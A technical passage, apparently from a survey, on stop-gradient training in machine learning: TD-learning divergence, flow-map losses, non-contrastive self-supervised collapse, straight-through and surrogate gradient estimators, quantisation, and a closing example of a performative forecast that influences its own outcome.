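| 5 | 1.47 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 2.16 | 1.49 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

Raising θ by 1 raises the estimate by 1 but the target by 1.8, so moving the estimate toward the target widens the gap between them. *TD Convergence* (2023) attributes the divergence in this example to the loss being more sensitive to the frozen copy of θ than to the live one, which is the case when γ is above ½. Keeping the frozen copy fixed for many updates, a common way to stabilise training, does not help here. With the frozen copy at θ′, the loss is lowest at θ = 1.8θ′, so θ grows by a factor of 1.8 each time the loss is minimised and the frozen copy is updated.

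The example breaks two of the conditions of the stopgrad regression principle, so it does not contradict the principle. The model cannot change one estimate without changing the other, and the training data leave out updates from state 2.

Including those updates can restore convergence. Suppose state 2 leads back to itself with probability 1 − ε and otherwise ends the game. State 2 then contributes 4θ(1 − γ(1 − ε)) to the gradient, and state 1 contributes θ(1 − 2γ). If the program updates both states equally often, θ moves towards 0 when γ < 5/(6 − 4ε), which is the condition in *TD Convergence*. At γ = 0.9, training converges for ε = 0.2 but diverges for ε = 0.1.

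If the program instead updates each state as often as the game visits it, state 2 gets 1/ε updates for every update of state 1. The total gradient is then (1 + 2γ + 4(1 − γ)/ε)θ, so the updates move θ towards 0 for every γ below 1.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a larger example by Leemon Baird. Five states lead to a sixth, which leads to itself, and all six estimates share a weight. Once the sixth estimate is large enough, five updates in each pass through the states raise the weight and one lowers it. The weight grows without bound, even though the model can represent the true values exactly.

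### When temporal-difference learning converges

Data are on-policy if states appear as often as they do when the policy under evaluation is running. For linear models, on-policy data are enough for convergence. Let e(s) be the difference between the current estimate for s and the estimate at the fixed point. The expected update moves the parameters closer to the fixed point if

E[e(s)²] − γE[e(s)e(s′)] > 0.

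In a long on-policy run, s and s′ have the same distribution, so E[e(s)e(s′)] cannot exceed E[e(s)²], by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The left-hand side is therefore at least (1 − γ)E[e(s)²]. In the two-state example, s is always state 1 and s′ is always state 2, where the error is twice as large, so E[e(s)e(s′)] does exceed E[e(s)²].

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1996) that training with linear models converges with probability 1 along a single endless run. A linear model usually can't represent the true values exactly, so the limit has some error. According to Brandfonbrener and Bruna, that error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error of the best linear approximation, or 100 times at γ = 0.99.

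Nonlinear models can diverge even on-policy. In another example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, described by Brandfonbrener and Bruna, a single parameter moves the estimates for three states along a spiral. There are no rewards, and the expected update pushes the estimates outwards forever. This example shows that off-policy data is necessary for divergence only in linear models and in tables with a separate number per state, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists it as necessary without that restriction.

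The main positive results for on-policy data are:

| Model | Extra conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate number for each state | None | Converges to the true values |
| Linear | Independent features | Converges, with the error bound above |
| Any smooth function | Every transition is as frequent as its reverse | The update is a true gradient and approaches a local minimum |
| Homogeneous network | Bounded growth with the weights | Estimates keep returning to a bounded region |
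| Network with at least one parameter per state | Well conditioned relative to how irreversible the transitions are | Converges to the true values |

The last two rows are Brandfonbrener and Bruna's theorems, for expected updates with infinitely small steps. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number multiplies its output by a fixed power of that number, as in relu networks without biases. The guarantee for homogeneous networks is weak, since it bounds the estimates only about as well as predicting zero everywhere would, and the estimates can exceed the bound between the times they meet it. The last theorem is much stronger, but it requires a parameter for every state, which few practical networks have. Its condition is easier to meet if the target includes several real rewards before it uses the model's own estimate.

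*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, 2026) shows convergence without a parameter per state, for infinitely wide two-layer networks. Training adds random noise to the updates and a penalty on large weights, which together pull the network towards a unique best fit for any frozen target. If this pull is stronger than the best fit's sensitivity to changes in the target, training converges exponentially fast to a unique fixed point. In the two-state example, adding only a weight penalty of ½λθ² to the loss changes the gradient to (λ − 0.8)θ, so θ converges if λ is above 0.8.

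The noise and the penalty also bias the estimates. Settai and colleagues bound this bias, and the bound worsens as γ approaches 1. Earlier results for nonlinear models had shown either that training converges or that the network learns new features, but not both.

### Flow maps

Some image generators turn random noise into an image by following a velocity v(t, x), which depends on the time t and the current position x. Following the velocity accurately can take a hundred evaluations of a network. A flow map F(t, u, x) instead gives the position at time u of a point that was at x at time t, so a single evaluation can replace many. F is usually written as F = x + (u − t)·f(t, u, x), where the network computes f, the average velocity between the two times.

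Moving the starting point along its own path does not change where it ends up. In symbols, ∂ₜF + ∂ₓF·v = 0, which in terms of f becomes

f = v + (u − t)(∂ₜf + ∂ₓf·v).

The training program does not know v. It draws a noise sample x₀ and an image x₁ and joins them with a straight line, whose velocity is w = x₁ − x₀. Many such lines can pass through a point, and v is the average of their velocities there. MeanFlow, a method from 2025, minimises the average of

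½‖f − w − (u − t)·sg(∂ₜf + ∂ₓf·w)‖².

The target is affine in w, so the stopgrad regression principle replaces w with its average, v. The result is the equation for f above. Shen and colleagues prove that only the true flow map satisfies it. Along any true path, the equation keeps F(s, u, position at time s) constant as s increases, and its value at s = u is the endpoint of the path.

Without the stop-gradient, the true flow map is no longer stationary, for the same reason as for states B and C in the game. At the true map, the gap between model and target is −∂ₓF·(w − v), which is pure noise. Training with the full gradient can shrink this noise by making the destination less sensitive to the starting point.

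In *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow*, Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on one-dimensional data with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. With the stop-gradient, the updates led to the correct mean and standard deviation. Without it, the mean was still correct, but the standard deviation was about 0.41.

Shen and colleagues stress that the problem comes from this simplified loss, not from full gradients in general. With v in place of w, the full gradient would be correct too. But v is unknown, and the stop-gradient makes it safe to use w.

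Goldstein and colleagues propose a different repair, called SGFlow, which subtracts the noise term explicitly:

‖∂ₜF + ∂ₓF·w‖² − ‖∂ₓF·(w − v)‖².

SGFlow replaces the unknown v with the network's own velocity estimate, f(t, t, x), inside a stop-gradient. The derivatives of F stay outside the stop-gradient, so the loss does not fit the regression principle, but a separate proof shows that the true flow map is its only stationary point. This update is also not the gradient of any function.

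### Convergence without a loss to descend

Shen and colleagues also study three relatives of MeanFlow. Improved MeanFlow uses the network's velocity estimate instead of w inside the stop-gradient. Eulerian self-distillation (ESD) enforces ∂ₜF + ∂ₓF·v = 0, and Lagrangian self-distillation (LSD) requires the destination to move with velocity v as the end time u increases. Both use the network's estimate of v, which a separate loss term trains. Shen and colleagues propose "slim" versions of ESD and LSD, which put every derivative of f inside the stop-gradient.

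The updates for MeanFlow, Improved MeanFlow, slim ESD and slim LSD all fail the symmetry test, so none of them is the gradient of a smooth functional. They nevertheless converge to the true flow map if f can be any sufficiently smooth function and training takes infinitely small steps. After training time τ, the MeanFlow model is

F_τ(t, u, x) = F₀(s, u, F*(t, s, x)), where s = u − e^(−τ)(u − t).

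Here F₀ is the initial model and F* is the true flow map. The trained model follows the true path from t to s and the initial model over the rest of the interval. At τ = 3, the true path covers 95% of the interval.

The formula follows from the update, which changes F at the rate (u − t)(∂ₜF + ∂ₓF·v). The second factor is the rate at which the predicted destination changes as the starting point moves along its true path. The model is correct by construction when u = t, since F(u, u, x) = x, and the update extends this correctness to longer and longer intervals.

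Improved MeanFlow and slim ESD follow the same formula, while slim LSD uses the initial model first and the true map second. For these three methods, the proof assumes that earlier training has made the network's velocity estimate exactly right. Simulations of the idealised updates matched the formulas almost perfectly, but they changed F directly on a grid of points, without a neural network.

The proof relies on infinitely small steps. Suppose that the MeanFlow model's error in f is a multiple of (u − t)ᵏ. The semi-gradient is (1 + k) times the error, so a step of size η multiplies the error by 1 − η(1 + k). With infinitely small steps, every such error shrinks. At η = 0.1, an error with k = 20 changes sign and grows by 10% at each step, and every fixed step size fails for some k. A network that can't represent such steep errors avoids this problem, but the proof assumes that f can take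 any smooth shape, so it doesn't cover such a network.

### Results on images

Shen and colleagues compared the stop-gradient placements on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID) for different numbers of sampling steps. FID compares generated images with real ones, and a lower value means better images. "Original" refers to the placement originally recommended for ESD and LSD.

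| Loss | Stop-gradient | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | None | 34.3 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 64.6 |
| ESD | Original | 122.0 | 18.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 50.0 |
| ESD | Slim | 25.4 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 31.2 |
| LSD | None | 291.9 | 10.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 60.8 |
| LSD | Original | 25.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 41.0 |
| LSD | Slim | 47.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 26.9 |

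The slim versions use about half as much memory as the losses without a stop-gradient, because the program no longer differentiates through derivatives of the network. Slim ESD also gives the best images of the three ESD versions at every number of steps. Slim LSD roughly matches the original placement from 10 steps upwards but is worse at one step, 47.6 against 25.3. This is a drawback because generating an image in one step is a main reason to learn a flow map.

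The theory does not predict these rankings. The original LSD placement has no known stationary point but produces the best one-step images in the table, by a small margin, while LSD without a stop-gradient has the true flow map as its unique minimum and produces the worst. Short runs on ImageNet, a larger image collection, gave similar results, with one-step FIDs of 128.7 for slim ESD and 195.1 for the original ESD, and 159.5 for slim LSD and 152.8 for the original LSD.

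In Goldstein and colleagues' separate CIFAR-10 comparison, no method was best overall either. SGFlow had the best FID at 10 steps, 4.00 against 5.26 for MeanFlow, but at one step its FID was much worse than MeanFlow's, 37.29 against 8.67.

### Image features that do not collapse

BYOL and SimSiam predict the encoding of one view of an image from that of another. An encoder that gives every image the same output makes this trivial and reduces the loss to 0, its minimum. Such a collapsed encoder is useless, but training usually avoids it. The stopgrad regression principle does not apply directly, because the differentiated part of the loss is the predictor applied to the encoder, while the target is the encoder alone.

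The smallest linear case, with encoder a, predictor b and loss ½(bax − sg(ay))², also shows how collapse happens. Here τ is again the average of xy, and ρ is the average of x² and now also of y². Without the stop-gradient, the average loss is

½a²(ρb² − 2τb + ρ).

Unless the two views are perfectly correlated, the bracket is positive for every b. Gradient descent with small steps therefore always shrinks a, and the encoder collapses to 0.

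With the stop-gradient, the gradients for a and b are ab(ρb − τ) and a²(ρb − τ). Both vanish at the best predictor, b = τ/ρ, for any a. Suppose ρ = 1, τ = 0.8, and training starts from a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. Infinitely small steps keep a² − b² constant, so training ends at b = 0.8 and a ≈ 0.92. The loss rises from 0.09 to 0.153 during training, whereas following the full gradient would reduce it to 0 by shrinking the encoder weight a to 0.

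Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, proved the corresponding result for linear networks of any width. Removing either the stop-gradient or the predictor drives the encoder's weights to zero, provided that the eigenvalues of a certain matrix stay bounded away from zero. Ponce and colleagues later proved, without that assumption, that removing the stop-gradient causes collapse.

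In the small example, the encoder learns only while the predictor is imperfect, because both gradients vanish once b = τ/ρ. This fits an experiment by Tian and colleagues on STL-10, another image dataset. Their features reached about 41% classification accuracy when they recomputed the best linear predictor at every step, and 74–75% when they trained the predictor by gradient descent.

Their linear analysis of how the two networks develop together makes further simplifying assumptions, for example that the data vary equally in all directions. But it led them to a method that sets the predictor directly from the statistics of its inputs. On ImageNet, this method reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for a trained two-layer one.

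In the linear case, collapse is still a fixed point with the stop-gradient. In the small example, starting from a = 0.3 and b = −0.5 leads to a = 0. Too much weight decay, a penalty ½λ(a² + b²), also causes collapse. According to Ponce and colleagues, nonzero fixed points exist for one-dimensional inputs only if τ² ≥ 4ρλ, which here means λ ≤ 0.16. In 10,000 random trials of such a model, they found that training reached a useful solution 82.0% of the time with a plain stop-gradient and 92.8% with BYOL's moving average, and collapsed in the other runs.

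For linear networks in general, Ponce and colleagues proved that fixed points are usually stable, so training that starts close enough to a useful fixed point converges to it. They have not proved that training from an ordinary starting point gets that close. For nonlinear networks, they showed that if training converges, the limit is usually not a collapsed solution. In their video experiments, the parameters never settled. Accuracy with the plain stop-gradient fell again late in training, while accuracy with the moving average levelled off.

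Other methods drop the stop-gradient and change the loss so that collapse no longer minimises it. VICReg (2022) adds a penalty when the variance of a feature falls below a threshold. In the small example, a strong enough variance penalty keeps a away from 0, and the full gradient then works. A 2025 method by Sansone and colleagues adds a classification task with randomly assigned labels, with a proof that the method prevents collapse. These losses are ordinary functions that gradient descent can lower. However, Ponce and colleagues report that VICReg-type methods often perform worse than those with a stop-gradient or moving average, and that VICReg itself had not yet succeeded at recognising actions in video.

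## Straight-through estimators and surrogate derivatives

The self-training losses use stop-gradient (sg) to remove part of a gradient. Networks with discrete parts, such as hard thresholds that output 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, have the opposite problem because autodiff gives them almost no gradient. A straight-through estimator lets such a network learn, but the network often minimises something other than its expected loss.

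### Hinton's rule and its code

In a 2012 online lecture, Geoffrey Hinton proposed treating the hard threshold as the identity function in the backward pass. Bengio, Léonard and Courville named this rule the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) and applied it to random units. Such a unit outputs 1 with probability p = σ(a), where a is its input and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) is the sigmoid function.

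With stop-gradient, the rule takes one line of code:

soft + sg(hard − soft).

The expression soft + sg(hard − soft) has the value of hard, but autodiff gives it the gradient of soft. In straight-through rounding, soft is x and hard is round(x). For a random unit, hard is the sampled bit b and soft can be its probability p, which gives p + sg(b − p). If the rest of the program computes a loss f(b), autodiff returns f′(b)·∇p. The expression thus joins the forward map of one function to the backward map of another.

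Bengio and colleagues tried this version and a simpler one that passes f′(b) directly to the input a, without the derivative of the sigmoid. The simpler one worked better. They tested a small network that classified handwritten digits, in which 2,000 units acted as switches for other units and about 10% were on at a time. The network misclassified 1.39% of the test digits with the biased straight-through estimator, 1.89% with an unbiased score-function estimator, and 1.60% with ordinary relu switches. The score-function estimator also needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the switches than for the rest of the network.

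Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) called the straight-through estimator "clearly" biased, but wrote that it has the right sign when the network has a single layer of such units. The sign is right only for some losses, and it can be wrong even with a single unit.

### One random bit

Let b be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let the loss be f(b) = (b − 0.45)². The loss is 0.2025 for b = 0 and 0.3025 for b = 1, so the expected loss is 0.2025 + 0.1p. Its derivative is 0.1 at every p, so p = 0 minimizes it.

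The straight-through estimator instead uses f′(b) = 2(b − 0.45), which is −0.9 for b = 0 and 1.1 for b = 1. The average is

(1 − p)·(−0.9) + p·1.1 = 2p − 0.9.

Below p = 0.45 this has the wrong sign. Gradient descent raises p when it is below 0.45 and lowers it when it is above, so training settles around p = 0.45, where the expected loss is 0.2475 instead of 0.2025. The sign would be right if f only rose or only fell between 0 and 1, but this f falls until 0.45 and then rises.

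The average 2p − 0.9 is the derivative of (p − 0.45)², which is the loss of the mean output rather than the mean of the loss. The two differ by the variance of the bit:

E[(b − 0.45)²] = (p − 0.45)² + p(1 − p).

Training minimises only the first term. At p = 0.45 that term is 0, so the variance makes up the entire loss.

*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) describes the straight-through estimator in general as replacing E[f(X)] with f(E[X]). The usual version evaluates the derivative of f at a sample instead of at the mean. For a quadratic f, this makes no difference on average because f′ is linear.

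The bias does less harm if the trained unit rounds its probability instead of sampling. Rounding 0.45 gives b = 0, the best bit. More generally, for any target c between 0 and 1, training settles at p = c, and rounding c gives the bit closer to c. Bengio and colleagues also replaced sampling with a threshold when they tested their networks. When many units interact, however, rounding each one separately is not guaranteed to give the best combination.

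### The tangent and the trapezium

The error has a simple source, which is easiest to see for a variable with any number of outcomes. Write outcome i as a vector I_i, with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and let π_i be its probability. The gradient of the expected loss is the sum of f(I_i)·∇π_i. Using the expected loss as a baseline leaves this gradient unchanged and gives

Σ_j π_j Σ_i (f(I_i) − f(I_j))·∇π_i.

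A program can therefore sample an outcome j and compute how much the loss would change if the outcome were i instead. Computing this exactly would require running the rest of the network on every outcome. The straight-through estimator instead uses the tangent to f at the sampled outcome, approximating the difference f(I_i) − f(I_j) by f′(I_j)·(I_i − I_j). The I_j term drops out because the ∇π_i sum to 0, leaving f′(I_j)·∇π, which is the autodiff gradient of f(π + sg(I_j − π)).

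The estimate is thus the exact gradient of an approximate expected loss, which replaces f with its tangent at the sample and holds that tangent fixed. If f is linear, the tangent is f itself and the estimate is unbiased. In the example, from 0 to 1, the tangent at 0 falls by 0.9 and the tangent at 1 rises by 1.1, while f rises by 0.1.

Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, trace this derivation to the 2023 paper that introduced ReinMax, a second-order correction. ReinMax uses the average of the slopes at the two ends:

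f(I_i) − f(I_j) ≈ ½(f′(I_i) + f′(I_j))·(I_i − I_j).

This is the trapezium rule for the integral of the slope, and it is exact for quadratic losses. For the bit, it gives ½(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1. A program that samples one outcome computes only one of the slopes, so ReinMax reweights that slope. For a single bit, it returns f′(1)/(2p) when b = 1 and f′(0)/(2(1 − p)) when b = 0, which average to the trapezium rule's value.

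| Derivative at p = 0.2 | b = 1 | b = 0 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 1.1 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.80 |
| ReinMax | 2.75 | −0.56 | 0.1 | 1.33 |
| Score-function | 1.51 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 0.71 |

ReinMax is accurate but noisy, and the noise grows as p approaches 0 or 1 because of the division. The score-function estimator does best in this one-bit example. But in a network with many random units, it multiplies each unit's ∇log p by the whole loss, including the noise from all the other units. People therefore accept some bias to avoid this noise.

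Wang and Bui measured the noise of ReinMax and the straight-through estimator in a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. With a code of four discrete variables, the standard deviation was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. They propose two successors to ReinMax. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisiest part of ReinMax with an average over several draws of extra random noise. ReinMax-CV subtracts a quantity that varies with the noise and adds back an estimate of that quantity's mean. In theory this correction leaves the estimator's average unchanged, but in practice it adds some bias because the public code that Wang and Bui follow ignores one path of the derivative.

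The comparison used handwritten digits and six code sizes. ReinMax had a test loss 10 to 36 points lower than the straight-through estimator, on values between about 100 and 137. ReinMax-CV improved on ReinMax for five of the six sizes, but only by 0.3 to 0.6 points, so most of the gain came from ReinMax's second-order correction. The new estimators take about three times as long to compute as the others.

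Higher-order rules do not look promising. Simpson's rule needs the slope at the midpoint of two outcomes, an input the network never receives, and a cubic rule needs second derivatives of the network. Wang and Bui also tried weighting the two end slopes unequally, but equal weights worked best.

### The same loss written two ways

The true gradient depends only on the loss of each possible outcome. The straight-through estimator and ReinMax also depend on the slope of f at those outcomes, so they depend on how the program extends f to values that the discrete variable never takes. Gourevitch and colleagues therefore treat the extension as part of the problem.

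The bit shows how much the choice can matter. Since b is always 0 or 1, b² equals b, and therefore

(b − 0.45)² = 0.2025 + 0.1b.

Replacing b² with b, as the right-hand side does, leaves the loss the same for every sample. But the straight-through gradient becomes 0.1, so training moves p toward the true optimum of 0 instead of stopping at 0.45.

ReinMax returns 0.1 on average for both versions, but other rewritings of the loss can change its result. Adding b − b³ leaves the loss unchanged at b = 0 and b = 1. The slopes of 0.2025 + 0.1b + (b − b³) at those points are 1.1 and −1.9, so ReinMax returns −0.4 on average, which has the wrong sign. The score-function estimator uses only the values of f, so no such rewriting can affect it. In a deep network, the extension is whatever the later layers compute from fractional inputs, and nobody chooses it deliberately.

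### Turning jumps into slopes

*Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) arrives at the straight-through estimator differently, by starting with an unbiased method. Its stochastic derivative uses the same kind of coupled runs as GradInf to record how a sampled value could jump when the parameter changes slightly. If a coin with p = 0.6 shows 0, raising p by a tiny ε flips it to 1 with probability 2.5ε, so the estimate is 2.5·(f(1) − f(0)), or 0.25 for the loss above. If the coin shows 1, the estimate is 0. The coin shows 0 with probability 0.4, so the average estimate is 0.1, the exact derivative, and the method works for any f.

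Reverse mode cannot use this directly because it passes back only one number per quantity and so cannot represent alternative outcomes. A smoothed stochastic derivative therefore replaces a jump of 1 that has probability 2.5ε with a deterministic move of 2.5ε. The ordinary chain rule then gives 2.5·f′(0) when the sample is 0, and the average over samples is f′(0) = −0.9.

Lowering p instead makes a 1 jump to 0. Smoothing that jump gives f′(1)/p after a 1, which averages to f′(1) = 1.1. This and the earlier derivative are both legitimate smoothed derivatives of the coin, as is any mixture of them whose weights add up to 1. Giving the earlier derivative weight 1 − p and this one weight p cancels the divisions, so the coin's derivative is 1 for either outcome, which is the straight-through estimator. Equal weights give the factors 1/(2(1 − p)) after a 0 and 1/(2p) after a 1, which is ReinMax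 for a single bit.

Arya and colleagues prove that smoothing is exact if the function that follows is linear over the range of the possible jumps, even if it is nonlinear elsewhere. One example cubes a geometric random variable, which counts coin tosses until the first success. At p = 0.01, half its values lie between 28 and 137, where the cube is strongly curved, but the bias is below 0.5% because the jumps are small. A bit always jumps the whole distance between 0 and 1, so all of the function's curvature over that interval affects the bias. In a particle filter, the resampled weights enter the likelihood linearly, so smoothing adds no bias, and it reproduces Ścibior and Wood's correction.

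### Spiking neurons

Neurons in a spiking neural network communicate by emitting brief pulses when their membrane potential u passes a threshold. Training usually replaces the derivative of the threshold with a surrogate, often the derivative of a sigmoid. This is a straight-through estimator with a curved soft function.

Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the Theoretical Underpinnings of Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, asked what justifies this. Consider a noisy neuron that fires with probability σ(u), taking the threshold as 0. Its expected output is σ(u), with derivative σ′(u). A surrogate derivative σ′(u) with the same steepness is therefore exact for the expected output of a single neuron. (As the coin shows, this does not make it exact for the expected value of a curved loss.)

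In a deeper network, the program samples one set of spikes and differentiates each layer's expected output given the sampled spikes from the previous layer. Multiplying these derivatives gives exactly the smoothed stochastic derivative of Arya and colleagues, again provided that the surrogate matches the noise. This condition gives a principled reason to choose one surrogate over another, but the modeller still has to choose the noise.

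It does not remove the bias, because the next layer's sigmoid is a curved function of the spike. If a hidden spike raises the next neuron's potential from −5 to 5, the firing probability rises from 0.007 to 0.993, a change of 0.987. The surrogate derivative is the connection's weight, 10, times the slope of the sigmoid at one end, which gives 0.066. This has the right sign but is about 15 times too small.

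Most spiking networks are deterministic, and the justification is even weaker for them. A hard threshold is the limit of a sigmoid as its slope goes to infinity, so a matching surrogate would also be infinitely steep. Training with very steep surrogates is unstable, so programmers use much flatter ones, which don't correspond to any noise in the network.

### No surrogate loss

The true gradient of a hard threshold is zero, so comparing a surrogate gradient with it is uninformative. Gygax and Zenke instead used a small network of steep sigmoids, whose true gradient exists, and replaced each sigmoid's derivative with that of a sigmoid a quarter as steep. In this network, a weight w feeds a unit g, which feeds two more units, one that raises the output and one that lowers it.

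At the chosen parameters, w's effect on the output has the same sign as the sum of two contributions, one for each route. With the true slopes, these are 0.0035 and −0.0007, so raising w raises the output. With the flatter surrogate's slopes, they are 0.0114 and −0.0173, so the sign flips and following the surrogate gradient would move w the wrong way. This happens because the second unit is close to saturation, where its true slope is nearly zero but the surrogate's is much larger, and the unit's larger weight then determines the sign.

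They also tested whether the surrogate gradient could be the true gradient of some other loss by numerically integrating it around a circle in parameter space. The true gradient integrated to 0, as any gradient must around a closed loop. The surrogate's integral was nonzero and did not vanish with finer steps, so for this network the surrogate is not the gradient of any loss.

The symmetry test gives the same answer for a much smaller network. Let the output be v·H(w), where H is the hard threshold, and let s′(w) be the surrogate derivative. For positive w, the surrogate gradient with respect to (w, v) is

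(v·s′(w), 1).

Its cross derivatives are s′(w) and 0, so it is not the gradient of any function unless s′ is zero. Gygax and Zenke think a different surrogate is unlikely to help in general, and no surrogate can help in this case.

Noise can make the average update a true gradient. If the hidden neuron fires with probability σ(w) and the surrogate derivative is σ′(w), the average update is (v·σ′(w), σ(w)), which is the gradient of the expected output v·σ(w). This works only because the output is linear in the spike. With a squared error on the output, the average update differs from the gradient of the expected error wherever v is nonzero and the firing probability is not ½.

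Surrogate gradients can still train good networks. In one experiment, Gygax and Zenke trained networks to turn 200 fixed input spike trains into 200 target trains. The deterministic network matched the exact spike timing slightly better than the noisy one, but the two did equally well on a measure that allows for small shifts. In a second experiment, on recordings of spoken digits, the noisy network reached 85.1% test accuracy and the deterministic one 84.3%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. The noisy network also worked with its noise switched off, whereas the deterministic network did poorly when they added noise. These experiments show that the method works with noisy neurons, but they do not test the advice to match the surrogate to the noise. Earlier studies had found training robust to the choice of surrogate.

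These programs often contain another stop-gradient. A neuron's potential resets after a spike, and most simulators block the gradient through that reset. The theory of smoothed derivatives suggests keeping this gradient. Gygax and Zenke found that keeping it hurt performance unless they scaled the surrogate derivative to a maximum of 1, in which case it made no difference.

### Quantised weights

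Quantised networks store their weights, and often their activations, in a few bits each, which saves memory and energy. Quantisation-aware training keeps a full-precision copy x of every weight. The forward pass uses the rounded value of x, and the straight-through rule applies the gradient computed for the rounded value to x itself. Small updates can then accumulate in x until the rounded weight changes.

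This procedure can behave like the random bit without any randomness. Let b be 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise, with the same loss (b − 0.45)². When b = 1, each update lowers x by 1.1η, where η is the step size. When b = 0, each update raises x by 0.9η. So x moves back and forth across 0 forever, and b is 1 in 45% of the steps, the fraction at which the rises and falls balance. The average loss over time is again 0.2475, which is higher than the 0.2025 from leaving b at 0.

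Three recent analyses prove what the straight-through rule does in particular models: Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*; Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*; and Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*. They make different assumptions:

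| Analysis | What training adjusts | Discrete parts | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | First layer of a two-layer network | One-bit weights and activations | Gaussian inputs, with labels from a network of the same form plus noise |
| Ichikawa and colleagues | A linear model | Weights and inputs of a few bits | Gaussian inputs, with labels from a noisy linear model; each example used once |
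| Ying | First layer of a two-layer network | One-bit activations | Two classes, inputs of bounded size |

Jeong and colleagues assume that a true set of n one-bit weights generated the labels, and ask how many examples are enough to recover it. On the order of n² examples are enough for the average of the weights over training to come close to the true weights, and rounding that average recovers them exactly. For the weights themselves to reach the true ones infinitely often, on the order of n⁴ examples are enough. For 1,000 weights, that is a million and a trillion examples respectively, ignoring constant factors.

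The proof shows that, with enough Gaussian data, the straight-through gradient is close to a fixed multiple of w − w*, the difference between the current weights and the true ones. A latent weight with the wrong sign therefore drifts towards the correct sign, and has the correct sign most of the time. With noisy labels, the gradient is nonzero even at the true weights, so the latent weights can keep drifting until one changes sign. Jeong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least roughly one half, the weights repeatedly leave the optimum and return to it. In their experiments, the method failed on some non-Gaussian data, and normalising the data restored much of its performance.

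Ichikawa and colleagues let the number of weights grow without limit, which makes the overall course of training predictable. The error stays on a plateau, then drops sharply and levels off. The length of the plateau depends on the range of the quantised values, and too narrow a range slows training and leaves a larger final error. Simulations with 900 weights agreed closely with the predictions. The equations for the error assume that the part of the weight vector unrelated to the true weights looks like Gaussian noise, which the paper does not prove.

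They also calculate where training ends when the steps are very small. If the ideal weight lies a fraction q of the way from the lower to the upper of two neighbouring levels Δ apart, quantising the weights adds an error proportional to Δ²q(1 − q). The expression Δ²q(1 − q) is the variance of a weight that spends a fraction q of its time at the upper level and the rest at the lower. The bit's penalty of 0.45 × 0.55 has the same form.

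Ying's result comes closest to naming a loss that the straight-through rule descends. The network has m hidden units with hard thresholds, and each unit's output counts with a fixed sign, plus or minus. The loss is a hinge loss, which is zero once the output favours the correct class by at least a set margin. Training starts with every weight at zero and uses the identity function's derivative for the thresholds. All the hidden units then keep the same weight vector u, apart from a common scale and their signs. If m is large enough, the output always clears the margin on one side or the other, so the loss depends only on whether the classification is right. For an example x with label y = ±1, the rule becomes:

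- if y·(u·x) is positive, leave u alone;
- otherwise, add ηyx to u.

This is the perceptron, an early learning rule for neural networks. It is also exactly subgradient descent on the latent loss max(0, −y·(u·x)), where a subgradient extends the gradient to convex functions with kinks. Because this loss is convex, Ying can use standard theory to bound how much the trained model depends on any single example, and from that how well it does on new data.

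The result holds only along this training path. Ying stresses that the update is not the gradient of the network's own loss. The trained network classifies exactly as the linear rule u does, so its hidden units add nothing to the classification. The latent loss is already at its minimum of 0 at the starting point u = 0, so a low latent loss does not by itself mean good classification. A separate theorem bounds classification errors if a linear rule can separate the two classes with a margin.

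None of these three analyses covers a large quantised model. In such a model, many layers train together, the inner layers receive inputs that change as earlier layers learn, and no known set of quantised weights generated the data. The analysis by Ichikawa and colleagues is closest to current practice, because popular methods for compressing a trained language model solve a problem of the same form one layer at a time, but it leaves networks with several layers to future work. Jeong and colleagues cite oscillations late in the quantised training of ImageNet classifiers that resemble the endless switching in the smaller models analysed here.

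## What a model can still be trained to influence when a gradient is stopped

Programmers sometimes use stop-gradient (sg) because they do not want a model to learn to affect some quantity, such as the outcome it is predicting. However, training can still favour models that affect the quantity even when no gradient flows from it back to the parameters. For example, the score-function surrogate sg(f)·log p has a stop-gradient around the loss f, yet programmers use it to lower f.

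### A forecast that changes its own outcome

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Some readers withdraw their money because of the forecast, so the probability of a run is

q = 0.2 + 0.5p.

The bank-run setting comes from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, and this formula belongs to a family that they simulate. The newspaper judges forecasts by the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The expected score is

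q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the forecast's inaccuracy, and the second is the uncertainty of the event. Substituting the formula for q gives 0.2 + 0.1p. The forecast p = 0 therefore has the best expected score, even though the probability of a run is then 0.2.

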